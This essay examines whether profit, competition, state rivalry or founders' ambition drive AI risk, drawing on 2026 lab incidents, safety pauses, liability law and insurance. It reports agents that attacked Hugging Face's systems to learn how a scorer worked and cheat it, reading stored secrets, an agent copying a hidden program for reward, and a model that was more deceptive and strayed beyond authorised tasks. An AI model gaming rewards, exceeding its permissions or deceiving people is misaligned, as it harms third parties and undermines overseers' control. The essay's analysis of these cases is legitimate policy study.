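Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical, but joined because they expected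 it to help the other agents cheat.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff found the connection on July 20, after agents set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's own systems. By then the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

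No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI ignored a warning to meet a deadline. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release, so stopping the run in June would have delayed only a measurement. The clearest sign of hurry is the restart on July 7, two days after responders found an intrusion that had lasted more than a week. Another week of investigation might have shown them why agents were using the store to talk to one another.

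Poor containment is a more direct explanation. The agents shared one set of credentials for the store, which had a path to the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that the instructions and software around its commercial models could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

A company under no commercial pressure could have made the same mistakes, because nobody had much experience of containing agents this capable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial motive, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

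The agents' own habits also mattered, and commerce may have played a larger part in shaping them. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work well with other agents, qualities that businesses pay for. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the discussion. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received a reward for a correct answer.

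OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. More checking would have taken staff time and slowed training, so the failure may partly come from an earlier decision about how much checking was enough. Wijk and colleagues could not determine this because their remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the events during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that the report discloses any important removals.

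### Pauses after the accidents

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acted on early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's policy. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned ones stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

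Anthropic's summer pause was similar. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped its higher-risk exercises for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, so the company gave up more than computing time. The table sets these pauses beside the two that came later in the year:

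| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | The break-in and Astra's cyber capability |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cyber tests | Several weeks | Incidents involving its own models |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
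| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first three followed accidents, and neither company seems to have suffered for them, since both grew by almost half between July and September. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes two rivals competing to look careful about safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

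OpenAI released Astra in the weeks after the August pause. A few days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to slow down, so the release supports the argument about competition more than the earlier pause weakens it.

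In late September OpenAI gave up something more valuable when it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

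OpenAI was taking in almost $1 billion a week, so if the shelved model would have raised sales by 5 percent for six weeks, holding it back cost about $300 million. The cost may have been higher, because revenue stopped growing that autumn while the company was seeking new investors. This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's record against the argument, but it is ambiguous. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have made the same choice just to protect its sales.

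### Refusing the Pentagon, and holding back Mythos

In February 2026, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The contract was worth a little over 1 percent of the company's revenue for the first half of the year. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was a larger danger because it threatened the company's other business. Anthropic told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

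Anthropic could not have known in February that it would come out of the dispute richer, so its refusal is evidence that a company will risk money for a principle. But the principle concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the refusal is weaker evidence about whether the company would delay a model that might escape control. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also argues that the public fight strengthened Anthropic's reputation with customers who want AI they can trust, and that restraint in training brings no similar benefit because customers cannot see it. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and late May, though growing revenue alone could explain the rise.

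The same essay makes a similar point about Claude Mythos. In April Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. It offered access by invitation instead, and by June around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had it. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but exclusive access became a selling point. On June 12 Anthropic took Mythos completely offline, along with the newer Claude Fable 5, to comply with a government order, so that shutdown is not evidence of restraint.

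### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next model is the most direct test, because no accident forced it and no rival had agreed to do the same. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

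If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, and revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, revenue at any later date would be about 16 percent lower. For a quarter like the third of 2026, that is $2.8 billion. The true cost is probably much smaller, because research continues during the delay.

The same fact limits the delay's benefit. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. If revenue also slipped by three days, Anthropic would lose about $0.2 billion a quarter. Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes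 over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss, because people who could have made the next model more capable are now doing other work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and at other times is left no choice by circumstances.

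METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

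This is a troubling result for a company that markets itself on safety, since more capable models will remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low. It does not show that Anthropic spent too little to save money, because nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment confidently, and a well-funded charity might have received a similar review. But a company that keeps building more capable models when it cannot measure a danger is accepting a risk that it could reduce by going slower.

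### What other industries show about competition and accidents

AI has too few companies and too short a history to measure how competition affects its safety, but older industries offer better data. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the finances of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their rates of accidents and less serious incidents. Less profitable airlines had higher rates, and the link was strongest among smaller airlines.

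This suggests that a lack of profit can be more dangerous than the pursuit of it, which matters for an AI company running out of money. But the correlation could have other causes. Accidents frighten passengers away and reduce profits, and bad managers can both lose money and neglect maintenance. Comparing one year's profits with the next year's accidents helps rule out the first explanation, but not bad management.

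In *Perils and Profits*, another study of American airlines, Peter Madsen (2013) instead found that accidents and incidents were most likely at airlines whose profits were close to their targets. A manager can make up a small shortfall by spending less on safety, but has less to gain from this when profits are far below the target or comfortably above it. If AI companies behave the same way, their riskiest quarters may be those in which one more release would satisfy investors.

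Neither study isolates the effect of competition. The United States came closer to a test in 1978, when it stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes. Competition increased, yet the accident rate continued to fall. Safety might have improved even faster without the change, but there was no race to the bottom. Airlines had two protections that AI companies lack. Federal inspectors continued to enforce safety rules, and crashes harm an airline's own customers.

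Car emissions tests are closer to the case of a pathogen filter, because the customer wants to pass and other people breathe the pollution. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often. Some of this difference may come from the neighbourhoods, because stations do not choose their locations at random. But these stations were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, so strict inspectors lost business to lenient ones, even though the law required all of them to apply the same standard.

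## Whether the danger would remain without the profit motive

Nearly all of New York's inspection stations were private, for-profit businesses, so private ownership and the profit motive cannot explain why stations with more competitors were more lenient.

People who blame capitalism for the danger from AI usually have four things in mind. Private ownership lets people outside government decide what happens to a company and its models. The profit motive is the aim of earning as much as possible for the owners. Competition means someone else can take a developer's customers, staff or place in history. Dependence on outside capital means a developer must keep persuading investors or lenders to pay for its next data center. A frontier AI company combines all four, but each can exist without some of the others.

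### Four imaginary developers

A company that owned every frontier model and expected no rivals would have less reason to hurry, even if it cared only about profit. Sales of its new model would mostly replace sales of its old one, an effect that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. If the old model earns $10 billion a year and the new one would earn $14 billion, a month's delay costs the monopolist about $330 million. A newcomer that could win the whole market with the new model would lose almost $1.2 billion by waiting a month. But the monopolist still has no financial reason to count losses that fall on other people, as in the earlier example, where a company with no rivals refused to spend $5 billion on a better pathogen filter.

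Even without shareholders, three nonprofits could still race for the credit of building AGI first. In Gan's model, the prize can be anything the developers value. Gan's three companies accept a month's delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety as would justify the same delay under a common rule. If winning mattered half as much to the nonprofits as to the companies, the figure would fall to 18.

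Scientists hurry to get credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins, a field with objective measures of quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished those structures faster and less accurately. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. A team that lost such a race received only about 20 percent fewer citations than the winner, so even a modest reward for being first can encourage haste.

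Two state laboratories in rival countries would have no shareholders or customers. A government has more reason than a company to care about a catastrophe, because its own citizens would be among the dead. But Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, and no court can make the United States pay for everyone else's losses. The reward for being first could also be larger than in any market if leaders expected the winner to dominate the loser.

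A company owned by its workers would let people who understand the technology decide how fast to develop it, and the petition that more than 1,200 employees signed suggests that many would vote for a slower pace. The company would still have to win customers from rivals, and it would struggle to pay for compute. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, or about $169 million for each of its 5,300 employees. A worker-owned company of that size would have to borrow most of the money, so it would need to satisfy lenders instead of shareholders.

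| Premise | Monopolist | Nonprofits | State laboratories | Worker-owned company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort costs money or time | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The developer bears only part of the loss | Holds | Holds, with fewer assets to pay for harm | Holds less, since citizens' losses count | Holds |
| Being first brings a large reward | Fails | Holds, as prestige | Holds, as power | Holds if it has rivals |
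| Funders penalise restraint | Holds only if it needs outside money | Donors might | Political leaders might | Lenders might |
| Customers, courts and governments do not correct for this | Holds, and customers cannot leave | Holds, with fewer paying customers | Holds, with no court above the state | Holds |

### Critics of the whole system

Some critics think the parts of capitalism cause harm in combination. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made this case in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave this way. Their managers can ask whether growth at any cost is a good idea, but the market does not reward them for asking. Chiang wanted companies to rethink how they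 practise capitalism rather than abandon it.

Chiang also concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI reflected Silicon Valley's own habits rather than a real threat. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between two things does not make one of them imaginary. Companies and AI systems may resemble each other because both pursue one goal at the expense of everything else people value. The later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents supports Alexander on this point, since the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and carried on. But Chiang's comparison also fits these agents, because their training had rewarded high scores much as a market rewards growth.

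Alexander had given his own account of the problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, a name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for a system that everyone in it may hate but nobody can change alone. In one example, a thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake and earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profits. A filter that costs $300 a month stops one farm's waste. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, so more and more farmers switch theirs off until nobody makes any money.

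A single owner of all thousand farms would keep the filters on, because each filter would cost $300 and save $1,000. In this example, private owners seeking profit ruin the lake only because they compete. If the waste harmed a town downstream instead of the fish, even the single owner would switch the filters off.

Alexander thought capitalism was a large part of Moloch but did not quite fit. *Notes From Moloch*, a selection of passages from the essay, lists arms races, scientific research and politics among the other areas where competitors sacrifice something they all value. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that competition is rarely so fierce. For example, PayPal and its rival X.com merged in 2000 instead of continuing to compete. People, unlike evolution, can also foresee a disaster and agree to prevent it. Frontier AI companies seem to have some room for restraint, since Anthropic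 could announce a six-week delay and see its shares rise.

The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote a socialist version of the critique, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), for the magazine Jacobin. Lovely argues that companies seeking profit impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. In Lovely's view, an AI that can do any job is an employer's ideal worker, so it will attract heavy investment. Once such an AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be so valuable that switching it off would be like unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders expect AI to make money unnecessary. According to the developer, they seek profit mainly to raise funds, but investors then press them for profit.

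Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could do irreversible political damage by concentrating capital further, even if it worked as intended and nobody misused it. Better tests and filters would not prevent this damage.

The funding figures strongly support Lovely's view. OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit. After it created a for-profit arm, Microsoft alone invested $13 billion, a hundred times as much. Without investors hoping for a return, frontier AI would have arrived much later, unless governments had paid for it, which they could have afforded to do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be about $120 billion a year, three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the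 third quarter of 2026.

### What markets contribute to safety

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, thinks the greater danger is developing AI too slowly. Lovely quotes his 2023 manifesto, which calls preventable deaths caused by slower AI "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a pause delays that benefit by six weeks, about 700,000 more people will die. But the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 12,000. Andreessen doesn't accept the extinction risk in this calculation, having called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. Someone who admires markets just as much but thinks the danger is real could still favor the pause.

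The economist Tyler Cowen made a more cautious case in a blog post in March 2023. He wrote that nobody could have predicted the effects of the printing press and that nobody can predict those of AI. He argued that the unusually stable period since the Second World War will end anyway, so a society that rejects AI may face the upheaval without the benefits. He also doubted that international cooperation was possible and thought that waiting would mean getting a Chinese version of the same problem. But if nobody can predict the effects, more time to observe them would be useful, and a society can slow AI development without rejecting AI.

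A stronger defence of markets is that they fund safety work and make accidents harder to hide. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's safety research used about $250 million of compute in 2025, nearly twice what OpenAI received in donations during its years as a nonprofit. Separate ownership helped expose OpenAI's runaway agents. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI's staff discovered that their own agents were responsible. If one organisation had owned both companies, it could have kept the break-in quiet.

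Rivals also limit what any one developer can do with its power. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Earth*, a reply to Alexander, that competition at the largest scale is the only robust cure so far for "system rot", which could also affect a global government. A monopolist with the only superhuman AI might be more dangerous than five careless companies, because nobody could resist its owners. But competition offers this protection only while no company gets too far ahead, and it does nothing to prevent misuse, for which one model with a weak filter is enough.

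### "The Chinese won't pause"

Many American officials give a reason other than profit for developing AI quickly. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. By this reasoning, abolishing the profit motive would change little, because the United States would still need the most capable AI.

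Rivalry with China poorly explains how the commercial race began. Google was afraid of losing its search business to Microsoft. Lovely describes how Google declared a "code red" after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and then rushed out its chatbot Bard in 2023 although employees had called it "a pathological liar". That year, Chinese researchers told Helen Toner, an AI governance researcher, and two political scientists that China's language models were at least two to three years behind.

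China is a more plausible reason for haste now that its best models are only months behind American ones. But the US government has not always treated competition with China as its only concern. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but the sales also gave Chinese developers more computing power and earned Nvidia a profit.

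Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about itself. The case for racing, as they present it, assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will. The top row of the table gives a country's payoffs on this view, which make the race a prisoner's dilemma. They say only the order of these numbers matters. The other two rows use invented numbers to show how their objections to racing change the country's choice.

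| | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is also dangerous | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Winning is also less decisive | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does. The second row subtracts 1.5 from both countries' payoffs if one races and 3 if both do. Racing is then better only if the rival also races, so a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back. In the third row, the winner gains 1 less and the loser keeps 1 more, and holding back is better whatever the rival does.

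The danger in the second row includes war as well as loss of control and misuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries that expect AGI to bring world domination have a reason to start a war before a rival gets it. Companies cannot bomb one another's data centers, so a race between governments could be more dangerous in this respect than one between companies.

The paper's other reply to Bessent is that a country can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation or careful deterrence. If the United States speeds up because it expects China to, China has more reason to do the same. But Coe and Dalton (2023) note that efforts to limit arms comprehensively have been rare, occurring only among the major powers between the world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. And a president who thinks the danger from AI is small will still believe the top row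 applies, in which a country gains by racing if it trusts its rival to hold back.

### What the Soviet Union risked without profit

The Soviet Union had no private weapons companies, shareholders or venture capital, yet it took enormous risks. From 1949 its first plutonium plant, near Chelyabinsk, poured radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. In 1957 a waste tank there exploded after its cooling system failed, and the authorities had to move about 10,000 people. They did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

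The Soviet biological weapons program is closer to the worst fears about AI, because an escaped germ can spread beyond anyone's control. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons, then secretly expanded the program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who later defected, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992.

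The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating. They were therefore racing against a country that had stopped. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe have the same difficulty telling whether a rival has stopped when they cannot see each other's models.

This history shows that removing the profit motive is not enough to make a developer careful. But Soviet managers also worked under a dictatorship, with production targets to meet and no free press to expose them, so it doesn't show that states are more reckless than companies. A democratic government might be more careful. Still, secrecy is common in military programs everywhere, and a state laboratory in a race with China would probably have fewer outsiders watching it than Anthropic has now.

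### Founders who wanted to build it

Ambition could drive the race even without shareholders or a foreign rival. In May 2015, months before they founded OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Altman told senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Money may have mattered more to him than this suggests, but he planned to compete with Google years before OpenAI had anything to sell.

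Mark Zuckerberg's spending on AI is also hard to blame on investors. He controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, and in 2025 he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being too slow was the bigger risk. When Meta announced higher spending plans that October, its shares fell by about 11 percent, which suggests that shareholders wanted him to spend less.

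J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they build it first and argue about it afterwards, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas program. American scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left for reasons of conscience. The others still had the war with Japan as a reason to continue, and they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

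Money still matters to many of the people building AI. Ethics Unwrapped also describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50 percent chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked why he helped to build it, he answered that "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

Lovely adds that the founders of the leading companies were the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of the people who came to fear human extinction from AI. Even if such founders are rare, a few are enough to create the danger. If 100 people could each start a frontier AI company, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of being willing to take the risk, the chance that at least one would be willing is over 99 percent. Capitalism strengthens this selection because a founder rejected by nine investors can ask a tenth. A government that controlled all the funding could stop a project with one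 refusal, but it could also give all the money to one reckless person.

### How much each explanation can claim

Nobody can say what percentage of the danger comes from each cause, because the causes strengthen one another. Ambitious founders need investors, and both can use fear of China to argue against regulation. It is easier to ask what would change if one cause disappeared.

Without the profit motive, developers would lose most of their funding and AI would advance much more slowly, at least until governments replaced the money. Profit and the outside capital it attracts therefore account for most of the current scale of AI development and a large part of its speed. Their share of the long-run danger is much smaller if the alternative is development by two state laboratories.

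Without China, American companies would still be racing one another, as they were in 2023. Rivalry between states had little to do with starting the race, though it explains much of Washington's reluctance to slow it down. That rivalry will become a larger cause of the race if Chinese models catch up or if governments take over AI development.

Different founders might have started the race later or run it more carefully. Replacing the current founders now would probably reduce the danger less, because their successors would face the same competitors and costs. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders are partial exceptions, since they have enough votes to accept a slower pace even if other shareholders object.

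## Liability, insurance and taxes on risk

A company with ambitious founders and close rivals will still take more care if taking risks costs it enough money. Courts can make it pay for harm after an accident, insurers can charge it for the risk every year, and a government can tax it before it releases a system. It is less clear whether any of these measures can work for the worst outcomes, because nobody can sue, pay a claim or collect a tax after human extinction.

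### When a company has to pay

Under negligence, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than it should have, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

Suppose a company could spend $60 million to test a model for another month, and the tests would reduce the chance of the model causing a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The tests are worthwhile for society because they prevent $80 million of expected harm. Under strict liability they are also worthwhile for the company, whose expected damages fall from $100 million to $20 million.

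A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a court may compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents and find that skipping the tests was negligent. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that in practice courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practices of its industry. If no AI company tests for that long, one that skips the extra month has met the standard and owes nothing. Competition that leads companies to take less care can therefore lower the legal standard too.

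Strict liability also affects whether a company releases the model. If the release would earn only $10 million after the tests, a strictly liable company would hold the model back, because it would still expect to pay $20 million in damages. Under negligence it would release the model, since it had tested properly and would owe nothing. But full liability can make a company too cautious when customers get much of the benefit.

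### Harm larger than the company

Neither rule does much to deter a judgment-proof company, which could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Consider a company with $50 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $2 billion safeguard would halve that chance and save society $5 billion in expected losses. It would save the company only $250 million (0.005 × $50 billion), so the company would not buy it.

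In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have led to a disaster too large to compensate. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system that runs a drug trial has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The victims' injuries are limited, but the developer also risked far worse harm by using a system that would do this.

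The damages in such a near miss would replace those that nobody could collect after the disaster. In the example of the $50 billion company, the disaster would leave $950 billion of harm unpaid, or $9.5 billion in expectation. If the company has a 20 percent chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $47.5 billion would add the same $9.5 billion to its expected costs (0.2 × $47.5 billion). If the safeguard also halves the chance of a near miss, installing it now saves the company an expected $5 billion, the same amount it saves society, so the company will spend $2 billion on it.

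Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. If the chance of a near miss were 5 percent, the damages would have to be $190 billion, which is more than the company has. Near misses must also have the same causes as disasters. Otherwise, a company could save money by fixing the faults that cause small accidents without doing anything about a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

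The law would have to change too. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In this example, if the victims' injuries came to $100 million, Weil's approach would call for punitive damages of 475 times that amount. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

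### California's suit against OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles the near misses Weil had in mind, since it did little damage but more capable agents could have done far more. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says, much as an economist would, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

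OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply might help in a negligence case, where a court would ask what other labs do, but California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and return any money it obtained improperly. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, Xinhua reports. If each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000, which OpenAI takes in every few minutes. If the court counted a million misled users the same way, the penalty would be $5 billion. The amount depends much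 more on what counts as a violation than on how dangerous the tests were.

OpenAI may have few profits to give up, because the model behind most of the attack was a prototype it did not plan to release. A court order to change its tests could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, but the order would be a safety rule rather than a charge for creating risk.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is closer to an ordinary liability case. It claims negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and wants Altman to pay personally for harm to Floridians. A personally liable founder would still owe damages if the company went bankrupt, but even a billionaire could pay for only a tiny part of a catastrophe.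 The suit is about ChatGPT, which Florida says has addicted children, so a victory would mostly make OpenAI and Altman pay for harm to users.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers want to avoid claims, so they can charge careless clients more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they take a precaution. Some insurers against cyberattacks, for example, refuse to cover clients until they have secure logins. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

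The evidence from pollution is mixed in an informative way. Trout cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic spills made them safer. An insurer can absorb small losses and adjust its prices later. A single enormous claim could ruin it, so it has to study the danger beforehand. Trout finds that frontier AI meets some of the conditions for insurance to reduce harm:

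| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Yes, because of the race for customers, the ease of copying safety research, and overconfident founders |
| Losses would be rare and very large | Yes |
| There are a few large clients, which insurers can afford to inspect closely | Yes |
| The insurer specialises in the industry or belongs to its clients | Not yet |
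| One insurer covers the whole industry, so that others cannot copy its safety work for free | Not yet |
| The law is clear about who pays, preferably without proof of fault | No |
| Insurers offer cover for catastrophes and companies want to buy it | No |

Trout was surprised to find that bankruptcy, which limits what a company pays for an accident, was not the main reason for carelessness. The most that commercial insurers could pay for one company's accident is about $20 billion. Alphabet and Meta could pay that much, although many AI start-ups could not in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gathered well over $100 billion each, so they probably could too. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. But this conclusion applies only to accidents that insurers could cover, because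 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

Trout thinks a government would have to make insurance compulsory, since overconfident founders buy too little and existing policies exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout's requirement would apply only to the leading developers and to specific catastrophes, with cover of $2 billion or more. A company could not insure itself through a subsidiary. If the law instead required about $100 million of cover for accidents of all kinds, the largest companies would insure themselves and little would change.

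Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. Probably none would cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage AI companies to set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its clients) and threaten to make existing insurers form a pool if the companies did not.

At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. A discount for good behaviour would hardly affect such a company's decisions. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because the company could not legally operate without insurance. Compulsory insurance would therefore act partly as a licence, issued by an organisation that loses money if it is too lenient.

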